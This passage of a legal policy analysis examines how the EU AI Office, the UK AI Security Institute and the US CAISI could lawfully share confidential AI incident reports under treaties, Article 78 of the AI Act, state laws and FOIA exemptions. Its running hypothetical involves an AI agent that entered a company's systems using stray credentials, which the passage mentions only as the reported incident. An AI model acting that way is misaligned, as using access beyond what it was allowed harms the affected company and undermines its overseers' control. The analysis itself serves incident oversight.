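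The convention itself would cover few AI incident reports because it concerns criminal investigations, and its usual users are police, prosecutors and judges. An AI agent that enters a company's systems with stray credentials does something that would look like a crime if a person did it, but perhaps nobody intended it. The AI Office also could not invoke Article 26 in its own name, because the EU is not a party to the convention, although most of its members are.

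### Deciding what is confidential by default

Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It requires a country to warn others promptly of an accident that may spread radioactive material across borders. The follow-up information includes the location, the assumed or established cause, the characteristics of the release and the protective measures taken.

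Article 5(3) of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law (1986), lets governments use the information they receive about an accident "without restriction", except when the notifying state provides it in confidence. Openness is the default so that a government can tell people near a border whether to stay indoors without losing time asking for permission.

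The article does not define "in confidence" or explain what a recipient must do when its own law requires disclosure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must also pass follow-up information to any party, member state or relevant international organisation that asks, with no express exception for confidential material. A notifying state could therefore lose track of who holds its information. Unless either state had opted out, the notifying state could take a dispute over Article 5(3) to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but the information would probably be of little use by then.

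Medical device regulators chose the opposite default, under which recipients may release nothing in a report without explicit authorisation from the regulator that wrote it. *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Criteria and Report Form* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), sets this rule for reports about dangerous devices. The exchange covers 26 countries, including the United States, the UK and China, as well as the European Commission. The reporting regulator can mark particular facts as suitable for release.

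The author also chooses who may receive the report. A report marked "confidential" goes only to regulators with which the author has a separate confidentiality arrangement. One marked "non-confidential" may go to every member of the exchange, but not to the public. Someone requesting the report under a records law might argue that the "non-confidential" label shows the information was not supplied in confidence, and an official would have to explain that the label refers only to distribution among members.

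This exchange is the closest of the four arrangements to what AI authorities would need. It covers commercial products on sale in many countries, and its reports often describe problems that have not yet led to a recall and have no established cause. But an AI authority would often want to share a report about a single incident, which IMDRF discourages unless the incident has clear implications for public health.

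Under strict originator control, a regulator that receives a report may contact the manufacturer only if the report's author agrees, and it should seek permission before taking national action that involves the manufacturer. These rules protect an unfinished investigation, but they can delay action by a regulator that thinks its own patients are in danger.

The practical safeguards are weaker than the ban on release might suggest. Members send the reports by email, and IMDRF says only that it may look into a more secure system later. Members need confidentiality arrangements with one another only "where possible". The guidance does not mention legally enforceable demands for disclosure, so whether a recipient must give warning of one depends on those arrangements.

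### What each clause promises when the law compels disclosure

| Agreement | Form | Main promise | When domestic law compels disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOSCO, paragraphs 10 and 11 | MOU | Disclosure only for permitted uses or under a legally enforceable demand | The recipient warns the sender, claims exemptions, and may then comply |
| Budapest Convention, Articles 26 and 28 | Treaty | The recipient honours the conditions it accepts | The recipient must say before receiving the information that it cannot comply; no procedure for a later demand |
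| Nuclear notification convention, Article 5 | Treaty | Free use, except of information given in confidence | No rule |
| IMDRF exchange | Guidance, supplemented by separate arrangements | No release without the author's authorisation | No rule in the guidance |

A clause that permits some disclosure can protect the sender better than an absolute ban. IMDRF's ban on release has no exceptions, so a recipient that obeys a court order breaks it, and the guidance does not require the recipient to tell the author first. IOSCO's clause permits disclosure in that case but gives the sender a chance to contest it. A binding agreement does not necessarily give clearer instructions either. The nuclear convention is a binding treaty, but it gives a recipient less direction about a records request than IOSCO's MOU does.

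### Applying the clauses to the hypothetical case

None of the four agreements would cover the EU AI Office's three documents, so the Office would have to borrow from those agreements when setting its own terms.

Before sending its own assessment, the Office could follow the Budapest model and ask the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI whether they can keep it from journalists and litigants. Neither institute could honestly promise that in every case, but each could explain which exemptions might apply. The Office could then decide whether sharing its views on a possible penalty is worth the risk of disclosure. It might well decide not to send the assessment.

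The fact sheet suits the nuclear convention's default, which lets recipients use information freely unless it was sent in confidence. If the Office wants hospitals and banks to act on the warning, asking recipients to get consent before each use would defeat the warning's purpose. The Office could leave out the method of entry or send it separately in confidence.

When the journalist's requests arrive, an IOSCO-style clause would require both institutes to tell the Office before they release the causal analysis. The Office could reply that the developer has not yet fixed two of the weaknesses and explain how an attacker might use them. An official who has to prove likely damage needs that kind of detail, which the institute may not have. Under IMDRF's wording alone, the institutes would have to refuse release without the Office's authorisation. If the law then forced them to release the analysis,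 the Office might not find out until the newspaper reported it.

The same duty to warn would apply to the plaintiff's subpoena. The developer could not rely on an IOSCO-style MOU to block the subpoena, and would need grounds in the law of the country where the plaintiff was suing.

Originator control would matter most if the Office sent the causal analysis only to the UK institute. A condition like those used under the Budapest Convention would require the UK institute to get the Office's consent before giving CAISI a copy. Under IMDRF's two-tier system, the Office would instead mark the report for restricted distribution and send it directly to each institute with which it had a confidentiality arrangement.

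IMDRF's guidance also lets a regulator show the manufacturer a draft before sending it abroad and invite comments on its content and distribution, mainly to catch technical errors. The AI Office could do the same with the fact sheet and any summary of the causal analysis. It would have good reason to withhold its own assessment, which would show the developer what officials thought of its explanation while they were still considering a penalty.

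## When a government may legally send an incident report abroad

A government that holds a confidential AI incident report usually has a duty to the developer not to share it, so it needs legal authority to send a copy abroad. The recipient's promise to keep the report secret does not provide that authority. EU law allows transfers to foreign regulators under certain conditions, while California's law does not list foreign governments among the permitted recipients. A US federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime.

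### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act sets the confidentiality rules for everyone who applies the Act, including the Commission and its AI Office. The rules cover the incident reports that developers of the most capable models file under Article 55. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but the *Article 78* page on the EU AI Act reference website gives a date a year later.

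Paragraph 1 requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It protects trade secrets and other business information, investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified material. In the hypothetical case, the developer's causal analysis would count mainly as business information. The Office's own assessment is less clearly covered, because officials wrote it rather than "obtained" it. But it would repeat much of what the developer told them, and the EU treaties separately bind officials to professional secrecy.

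The protection for trade secrets has exceptions, set out in the EU's trade secrets directive. One covers people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. That could help a whistleblower, but it gives the Office little basis for routinely sending reports abroad.

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The Office would therefore have a weak legal basis for demanding extra logs only because a foreign institute wanted them. The duty to delete does not bind a recipient in London or Washington, so the Office would have to include that duty in its terms for sharing the data.

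Paragraph 3 covers confidential exchanges among EU authorities about certain high-risk systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. If disclosure would endanger security, the authority holding the information must consult the authority that supplied it and the body using the system before disclosing it. This is weaker than originator control because it requires consultation but not consent.

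Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". It creates no new power, and if it already allowed confidential exchanges with other countries, paragraph 5 would have little purpose. The Office would therefore be safer removing the confidential details from its fact sheet before sending it to London than relying on paragraph 4 to send it at once. Paragraph 1 would not prevent the transfer once those details were removed.

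### Sending confidential information outside the EU

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries on five conditions:

- The exchange is necessary.
- It complies with the relevant international and trade agreements.
- The recipient is a "regulatory authority".
- The two sides have already concluded a confidentiality arrangement.
- That arrangement guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

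#### Whether a safety institute is a regulatory authority

Read literally, the third condition excludes both recipients in the hypothetical case. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI Office with the UK AI Security Institute and noted that, of the two, only the Office helps implement rules and investigates infringements. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the first of those agreements, from 2024, with a proposed California law that would have carried penalties.

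The Act does not define "regulatory authorities". It uses a broader phrase, "public authorities or bodies", in the neighbouring Article 77 but not here.

The institutes arguably qualify because they do the nearest equivalent work in countries without a general AI regulator. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices contains an almost identical sentence, which suits that field because most countries have a device regulator. The AI Act's drafters may have borrowed the wording without considering safety institutes. A court might accept that argument, but the Office would risk a developer's trade secrets by relying on it.

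The Office could instead send the report to a body that is clearly a regulator, such as the UK's data protection authority or the US Federal Trade Commission. That body could pass the report to the institute if the arrangement allowed it to, but another set of officials would then hold a copy.

#### Who judges adequacy

Article 78 does not specify who decides whether confidentiality is adequate, or by what criteria. *Recital 167*, the passage on confidentiality in the Act's preamble, repeats the interests in paragraph 1 without mentioning other countries. In practice, whoever signs the arrangement will have to decide. Member states can sign their own, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same recipient. The EU's courts could review the European Commission's decision, but only if someone found out about the transfer and challenged it.

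Other EU laws are more precise. For transfers of personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists factors that the Commission must weigh before deciding, and the Court of Justice requires protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The EU's main law on financial markets requires foreign regulators to offer professional secrecy at least equivalent to its own. A court could apply a similar test to the AI Act, or decide that "adequate" on its own sets a lower standard.

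#### Recipients with broad records laws

If "guaranteeing" meant certainty, no authority subject to a freedom of information act could qualify, and neither could the EU's own institutions, which have a public-records law. A more workable standard would require the recipient to have an exemption strong enough for the particular document and to have promised to use it. The same institute could then qualify to receive the causal analysis but not the Office's views on a possible penalty.

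Medicines regulation supports this reading. The Commission and the European Medicines Agency have had confidentiality arrangements with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2003, even though the US Freedom of Information Act applies to the FDA. The comparison with CAISI is imperfect because Congress later gave the FDA a specific exemption for some drug information that foreign governments supply in confidence.

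#### Whether an arrangement exists

Neither the EU's arrangement with Singapore nor the mission statement of the network of safety institutes has any published confidentiality terms, so it is unclear whether either would satisfy Article 78(5). The Commission could have concluded another arrangement without announcing it, since Article 78 does not require publication.

A new confidentiality arrangement might take time. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding document with Switzerland because the Council, which represents the member states, had not approved it. The Commission could argue that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act already permits it to sign such an arrangement, but it would probably consult the Council anyway.

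Mishandling confidential information can also make the Commission liable for damages. Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence against his employer. The Commission then gave the company copies of documents that helped it identify him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half his losses because he was partly to blame. A developer could bring a similar claim over an unauthorised transfer, but it would have to prove that the transfer caused its loss.

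### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It left Article 78 unchanged, since the next article amended after Article 77 in the final text is Article 95 (Council of the EU, 2026).

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, which would probably include the agent in the hypothetical case. Under the new Article 75a, the Office may use information it collects with its investigative powers over these systems only for the purpose of the AI Act.

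Checking whether the developer complied with the Act clearly serves that purpose. Helping a British institute test another company's model may not, although the Office could argue that the Act provides for foreign exchanges. Even within the Commission, the amending law's preamble allows officials to use information from an AI Act case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees.

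The limit does not cover what the developer first reported under Article 55. The Office would therefore need to record the legal basis on which it obtained each document before deciding what to send.

The amendments also deny a company under investigation access to the Office's internal documents. If the Office sent its assessment to the UK institute, the company could request it under British records law and might obtain a document that EU procedure would have withheld.

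When the Office receives an incident report about a high-risk system it supervises, it must promptly pass the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its representative is based. That state may also be able to send the information abroad under its own confidentiality arrangement.

### California and New York

#### California's list of recipients

SB 53 allows California's Attorney General or its Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports "to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies", according to the text on Counsel Stack. The list includes no foreign government. It would serve little purpose if other recipients were allowed, though state officials could argue that the law does not expressly forbid them.

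A foreign institute would therefore normally have to get a Californian report through the US federal government. SB 53 does not restrict what a federal agency may do with a report after receiving it. When state officials transmit a report, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They could reasonably ask the federal agency to consult them before sending the report overseas, but the law does not require them to ask.

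Some reports may fall outside these rules. In the most urgent cases, the authority that the developer must tell could be the police. The list of recipients applies to reports that the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services transmits, and the public-records exemption applies to reports submitted to the Office. Other laws would have to protect a copy that goes only to the police.

California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. The federal rule need not require that the state receive a copy, so a report could go only to the federal government, and California's list would never apply to it.

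From January 2027, the state will produce an anonymized annual summary of incidents. It must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity, so a foreign institute could use it to follow trends but not to investigate a particular fault.

#### New York's broader wording

New York's RAISE Act lets a new state AI office send reports to "other governmental entities" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The office may consider the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The text's definitions do not include that term, so it is unclear whether a foreign ministry or safety institute counts.

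The ordinary meaning of the phrase would include both. New York also dropped California's list of recipients, which suggests it deliberately chose to allow more of them. But the law's public-records exemption for transmitted reports is most useful for copies held by New York agencies, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly of those agencies.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the new office can make rules, and it could use that power to settle the question. Until it does, a developer should assume that New York might send its report abroad directly. New York also protects trade secrets less than California does, because its officials "may consider" the risk to them, while California's officials must.

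### US federal officials

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information they learn at work unless the law authorises the disclosure. It covers trade secrets and a company's processes and operations, so it would cover much of the causal analysis in an incident report. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Act has no general exception for disclosures to foreign governments.

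In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure only if the agency made it under authority from Congress and followed the proper procedure. A non-binding MOU between CAISI and the UK institute would not meet that test. The Court also held that companies cannot sue under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. That remedy is most useful to a developer that learns of the transfer beforehand.

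An FDA regulation allows the agency to give confidential commercial information to foreign counterparts that can protect it and have promised in writing not to disclose it. For trade secrets about manufacturing methods, the FDA generally also needs the company's written authorisation. CAISI would need similar authority to send a causal analysis abroad against a developer's wishes.

CAISI's agreements with developers may include consent to send incident reports abroad. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, before CAISI was renamed. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the US institute planned to work with its UK counterpart on safety feedback to the companies. Both companies therefore had reason to expect that British officials would see some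 test results, but that does not mean they agreed to share later reports of their own failures.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Before sending a report abroad, CAISI officials would have to check the current terms for each company, because a transfer that one developer has accepted could breach another's agreement.

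### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute holds information that companies provide voluntarily, so contracts and the law of confidence matter more to it than a reporting statute does. A contract can name the countries or bodies that may receive the information, and the 2024 UK–US MOU leaves such terms in force.

The law of confidence can protect a developer that has no contract. Under *Coco v Clark*, an English case from 1969, the information must be confidential in nature and the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply a duty of secrecy. The claimant must also show unauthorised use, usually with some resulting harm. A causal analysis that a developer sends in confidence to a government laboratory would probably qualify.

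The UK Supreme Court applied similar principles to a public body in *Ingenious Media* (2016). A senior tax official had given journalists an off-the-record briefing about an investment company and its founder. The court held that the tax authority had breached its duty of confidentiality, even though the official thought good relations with the press would help the authority's work. The UK institute likewise could not justify sending a report abroad merely because it hoped for something useful in return.

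A UK institute would have a better case for sending a report abroad if the danger were urgent. In *Woolgar* (1999), the Court of Appeal allowed police to pass a nurse's confidential interview to the nursing regulator, which needed it to protect patients. The court said that police should normally tell the person concerned first, to give that person a chance to object. An institute that knew of an unfixed weakness in a model used by American hospitals could make a similar argument. But *Woolgar* concerned a British regulator with its own duties of confidentiality, and a judge might want more evidence before approving a transfer abroad.

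Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the UK institute and the AI Office share incidents reported to them domestically, but monitor highly sensitive ones, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, separately. That would protect proprietary information, but it could also exclude from sharing incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which other governments had good reason to want to know about.

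### Developer consent

Consent is often the simplest legal basis for a transfer. A developer can consent in advance through its contract with an institute, or after an incident for a particular document. Useful consent specifies who may receive the report, how they may use it, and whether they may share it further.

Companies planning a merger often sign waivers that let competition authorities in Brussels and Washington discuss their confidential documents. The companies usually benefit, because coordination can speed up approval and reduce the risk of conflicting demands. An AI developer that has just reported a serious incident has less reason to sign a waiver, unless the receiving government promises not to use the report for enforcement.

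The developer's consent covers only what it is entitled to release. In the hypothetical case, the log extracts might also contain users' messages and confidential information from the company whose systems the agent entered. The developer cannot consent for that company. It also cannot authorise the release of the AI Office's assessment, which is kept secret to protect the Office's investigation as well as the developer's business.

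The developer's agreement also does not remove every statutory restriction on the government. If SB 53 bars California from sending a report to the UK institute, the state cannot send it even if the developer agrees. The developer could send the institute its own copy, since the law's list of permitted recipients restricts state officials and not the company. That avoids the legal problem, but the institute would have to trust that the developer had sent everything it told California.

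### Laws that restrict transfers to foreign authorities

Data protection law can block part of a report even when confidentiality law allows the transfer. EU institutions have their own rules on sending personal data abroad. The Commission has found the UK's data protection adequate, which makes it easier to send logs there. Its equivalent decision for the United States covers companies that join a certification scheme, so it does not cover CAISI, which is not a company. Before sending the logs to CAISI, the Office would have to remove the personal data or find another legal ground, such as an important public interest.

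Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to provide data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious.

The Chinese term for "law enforcement" can include agencies that enforce administrative rules, so it probably covers the AI Office, which can fine developers. A Chinese developer that sells a powerful model in Europe could then face conflicting duties. The AI Act would require it to report a serious incident promptly, while Article 36 could require it to wait for approval before sending logs stored in China. The developer could reduce this conflict by storing the logs of its European service in Europe.

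A safety institute with no enforcement powers may fall outside Article 36, but a Chinese company would still have to consider China's laws on state secrets, personal information and data exports before sending the institute anything. Without enforcement powers, the institute would also find it harder to qualify as a "regulatory authority" under the EU's Article 78.

Article 36 does not stop the Chinese government from sharing data itself. It requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under Chinese law and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The government could therefore send an alert through the planned US–China channel even when the developer could not lawfully send the underlying logs to a US enforcement agency.

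## How United States public-records law treats information from foreign governments

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has no general exemption for information that a foreign government sends in confidence. A CAISI official who wants to withhold the EU AI Office's documents from the journalist must find another ground. Congress has written special protections for several agencies that receive foreign information, but CAISI is not one of them. The developer's trade secrets would probably still be protected. The Office's own assessment of the developer has much weaker protection unless US officials classify it.

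### How FOIA applies to a document from abroad

Anyone, including a foreign journalist, can make a FOIA request without giving a reason. CAISI has to answer such requests because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that FOIA covers documents that an agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. A document written by a foreign government can therefore be a US agency record.

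The AI Office might state in a covering note that it keeps control of its documents. Courts consider whether an author meant to keep control, and they have accepted a version of that argument for papers that Congress sends to agencies. But they also consider whether the agency's staff read and relied on the document. If CAISI used the causal analysis to design new tests, a court would probably treat the analysis as CAISI's record despite the note.

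FOIA has nine exemptions. An agency that relies on one must still release any part of the document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Only the privacy exemptions involve a public interest test, so the journalist could not defeat the others by showing that the story matters. Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. This requirement makes it harder to withhold a report on a fault that the developer has since fixed and publicly described.

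Exemption 7(D) is the only exemption that mentions foreign authorities. It protects the identity of confidential sources, including a "foreign agency or authority", but only in records that an agency compiled for law enforcement. CAISI does not enforce laws, so it could rarely use any part of Exemption 7. Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, would cover most names of engineers and users in the logs.

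No exemption specifically covers descriptions of how to exploit a model. Agencies withheld information about security weaknesses under Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). To withhold such a description, CAISI would have to show that it was classified, commercially confidential or protected by another statute.

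### Exemption 1 and the cost of classification

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 sets the rules for classifying it. The order defines "foreign government information" to include information that a foreign government, or an international organization of governments, provides expecting the United States to keep it confidential. The definition also includes information that US officials produce under a joint arrangement that requires confidentiality. The AI Office's documents would probably meet this definition if the Office asked for confidentiality when it sent them.

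Meeting that definition does not make a document classified. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1 sets out four conditions:

- An official with the authority to classify information makes the decision.
- The US government owns, produced or controls the information.
- The information falls into a category listed in the order, such as foreign government information.
- The official concludes that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can describe the damage.

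According to the guide, an agency cannot withhold a document just by showing that it could have classified it. CAISI would therefore need someone with classification authority, probably elsewhere in the Commerce Department, to classify the document.

The last condition is easier to meet for foreign information. Under *Executive Order 13526*, officials presume that disclosing such information without authorization damages national security, a term that includes foreign relations. Courts have often accepted diplomatic harm as a reason for secrecy. The guide cites *Peltier v. FBI* (2007), in which the FBI had received the information on the express condition that it stay confidential, and *Azmy v. Department of Defense* (2008), in which a judge accepted that foreign governments would cooperate less if they could not trust the department. A written promise from CAISI would support the same argument,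 but a judge might want a fuller explanation for a document about a commercial AI agent than for one about terrorism suspects.

#### The British letter in *Weatherhead*

Judges can read the same document and disagree about whether releasing it would cause harm. In 1994, the British Home Office wrote to the US Justice Department about two women whom Britain had extradited to stand trial for conspiring to murder a federal prosecutor. A defense lawyer requested the letter under FOIA. The State Department asked for Britain's views and classified the letter after Britain refused to agree to its release.

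The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *United States v. Weatherhead* (1999), describes what followed. The trial judge first ruled for the lawyer, then read the two-page letter and decided the government could not release any of it. Two of the three appeal judges read the letter, called it "innocuous" and ordered disclosure. They rejected the argument that breaking a foreign government's confidence was harmful whatever the letter contained. The Supreme Court later vacated their decision, so it is not binding precedent.

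The classification order that applied to the British letter did not presume that disclosing foreign information would cause damage. The 2003 amended version of *Executive Order 12958* included that presumption, and Obama's order kept it. The government would therefore start from a stronger position today, though a court could still check whether officials followed the order's procedures.

CAISI should not rely on classifying a document after the journalist asks for it. The order allows this for information the government has not previously released, but only through a document-by-document review that a senior official directs or personally takes part in. The order also forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, and classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. A general explanation of why AI agents pick up stray credentials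 might count as basic research.

#### What classification does to a warning

Classification also limits who can use the report. A reader normally needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the contents. CAISI could not send a classified fact sheet to a hospital's security team or to another AI company's engineers if they lacked clearances. Its own researchers might not be able to load classified logs onto the computers they use to test models.

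The order permits lighter handling of some foreign information if the information still gets at least the protection the foreign government required. People without clearances may then read it if they need it for their work. This could suit the causal analysis, which a small group of researchers would use, but it would not help with a warning meant for thousands of businesses.

### Exemption 3 and the agencies Congress has protected

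Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must leave the agency no discretion over disclosure, set particular criteria for withholding, or identify particular types of information to withhold. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also cite the exemption. An MOU is not a statute, so CAISI's promise to the AI Office would not qualify.

#### The securities regulator's provision

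In 1990, Congress protected some records that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, obtains from its foreign counterparts. Under section 78x(d) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the SEC "shall not be compelled to disclose records obtained from a foreign securities authority" if the foreign authority has "in good faith determined and represented" that public disclosure "would violate the laws applicable to that foreign securities authority". The SEC must also have obtained the records under a memorandum of understanding or another procedure it has authorized.

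The provision gives a non-binding MOU a legal effect and makes the originator examine its own law. If a similar rule covered CAISI, the AI Office could probably make the required statement about the causal analysis by citing Article 78 of the AI Act. It would have more difficulty making that statement about a fact sheet from which it had already removed the confidential details.

The statute prevents others from compelling the SEC to release the records, but the SEC may still choose to release them. It cannot use the provision to withhold information from Congress, or to disobey a US court order in a case that the United States or the SEC has brought. A separate clause protects information that a foreign authority has told the SEC, in good faith, is legally privileged.

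#### Comparable provisions for other agencies

| Agency | Statute | Foreign information covered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 15 U.S.C. 78x(d) | Records from a foreign securities authority | The authority states that disclosure would break its own law |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 15 U.S.C. 57b-2(f) | Material from a foreign government agency | The agency asks for confidentiality as a condition of providing it |
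| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 15 U.S.C. 2078(f) | Material from a foreign government agency | The agency asks for confidentiality as a condition of providing it |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 21 U.S.C. 379 | Some information about drugs, including warnings of serious danger | The foreign government supplies it voluntarily and in confidence, under a written agreement |
| Defense Department, Coast Guard and the Energy Department's national security programs | 10 U.S.C. 130c | Sensitive information from foreign governments and international organizations | The originator is withholding it too, and usually has asked for secrecy or made it a condition |

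The FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission have the easiest rule for an originator to satisfy, because the originator only has to request confidentiality, even if its own law would allow publication. The FTC's provision is less permanent than the others because it comes from a 2006 law on cross-border fraud, which Congress last extended in 2020 and which expires in September 2027.

The FDA's provision is the closest in subject to an AI incident report. It covers information that alerts the US government to a possible need for an investigation, as well as information about drugs likely to cause serious harm. If the written agreement sets no end date, the protection lasts at most 36 months. That might be long enough to protect information about a flaw the developer can fix by retraining the model, but some trade secrets stay valuable for longer.

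Protection under section 130c depends partly on whether the originator is itself withholding the document. If the EU released a document to someone in Brussels, the Defense Department could no longer say that the EU was withholding it. A separate statute, 49 U.S.C. 1114(f), protects some foreign information held by air accident investigators.

None of these statutes covers CAISI or NIST, since they name other agencies. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists one provision written for NIST, which covers information from its investigations of building failures if its director finds that disclosure might jeopardize public safety. In 2011 a court accepted that provision for records about the collapse of a World Trade Center building. Congress has thus protected NIST's safety investigations, but it has not done the same for AI incidents.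 A statute's absence from the list proves little, because the list includes only statutes that courts have considered and omits even the SEC's provision on foreign records.

The AI Office could get better protection by sending its documents to the FTC. A copy that the FTC passed to CAISI would probably lose that protection, because the statute excuses only the FTC from disclosure.

A treaty could also protect this information. The Department of Justice's list includes mutual assistance treaties with South Korea, Switzerland, Denmark and Australia, because courts have accepted their confidentiality clauses under Exemption 3. A treaty on AI incidents could include a similar clause. The treaty would probably need the Senate's consent, and it might also have to cite Exemption 3 because of the 2009 rule. All four listed treaties are older than that rule.

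#### Information that a developer sends directly

A developer can sometimes get stronger protection by giving CAISI the causal analysis itself. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), a federal laboratory may not disclose confidential commercial information obtained from a partner in a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory can also protect results of the joint research from FOIA for up to five years. Courts have accepted this provision under Exemption 3.

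NIST has used cooperative research agreements for its AI safety consortium, but it described its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda. Whether a developer has this protection depends on which kind of agreement it signed. Even under a cooperative research agreement, the statute covers only what the laboratory obtains from its partner, so CAISI would have difficulty claiming the protection for a copy it received from the AI Office.

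The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also treats companies and foreign governments differently. It exempts from FOIA certain technical details of cyber threats that companies share with the federal government under the Act. Those details can include a security weakness or a method of defeating a security control, so the exemption might cover part of a report about an agent that used stolen credentials. But foreign governments fall outside the Act's definition of who may share information this way. The Act originally ran until September 2025 and has since depended on extensions by Congress.

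If the developer and the AI Office both sent CAISI the same analysis, CAISI would hold two copies with different legal protection. An official might withhold the developer's copy under Exemption 3 but have to justify withholding the AI Office's copy under Exemption 4.

### Exemption 4 and the developer's commercial information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a "person" and that is privileged or confidential. It would probably do more than any other exemption to protect the causal analysis, because it requires neither classification nor a special statute for CAISI.

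#### What counts as commercial

Exemption 4's trade-secret category is narrow. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, requires a direct relationship between the secret and the process of making a product. In a 2001 case about airbags, it held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets. By the same reasoning, the category could cover a developer's training method but not its model's tendency to use stray credentials.

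Most cases concern the broader category of commercial information, and courts give that term its ordinary meaning. The guide cites a 1987 decision about safety reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit that serves nuclear plant operators. The court treated the reports as commercial because their release could materially affect the operators' business. The full court later vacated the decision on other grounds but agreed on this point. AI incident reports are similar because they can also describe dangerous failures in a commercial operation.

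The D.C. Circuit's 2023 decision in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* makes the argument harder. The court held that information must be commercial "in and of itself" and that the commercial consequences of disclosing it are not enough. An explanation of how the developer trained and tested its agent should pass that test, but an admission that managers ignored a warning might not if it is commercial only in the sense that publishing it would drive customers away. CAISI might then have to release the admission while withholding the technical explanation around it.

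#### What counts as confidential

For nearly 50 years, courts let agencies withhold commercial information only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm (McCarthy, Wolff and Sterling, 2019) or, in some cases, other kinds of harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual stores received from food stamps, and a grocery trade group fought the release. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether an assurance is always necessary.

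The Justice Department issued guidance on the decision a few months later. The guidance does not bind courts, but Inside Government Contracts' *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Treatment of Confidential Information* (2019) describes it as a useful indication of how agencies will first respond to requests.

The causal analysis fits the *Argus Leader* test fairly well, because the developer keeps it private and reported it to the AI Office under a confidentiality rule. CAISI would give its assurance of confidentiality to the Office instead of the developer, but the test does not require the owner to receive the assurance directly. A clear promise of confidentiality in the terms of transfer would therefore be useful evidence of that assurance.

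Under the 2016 amendment, CAISI would still have to foresee harm from disclosure. Since *Argus Leader*, judges have disagreed about what kind of harm Exemption 4 requires. An official should be ready to explain how a competitor could use the training details, rather than rely on a "confidential" marking.

#### Whether a foreign agency is a "person"

The AI Office is probably a "person" for this purpose. The statutory definition includes public organizations other than an "agency", and "agency" means a body of the US government. In *Stone v. Export-Import Bank* (Morgan 1977), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a bank that was an agency of the Soviet government was a person. A foreign regulator differs from a trading bank, but the definition does not depend on whether the organization does business.

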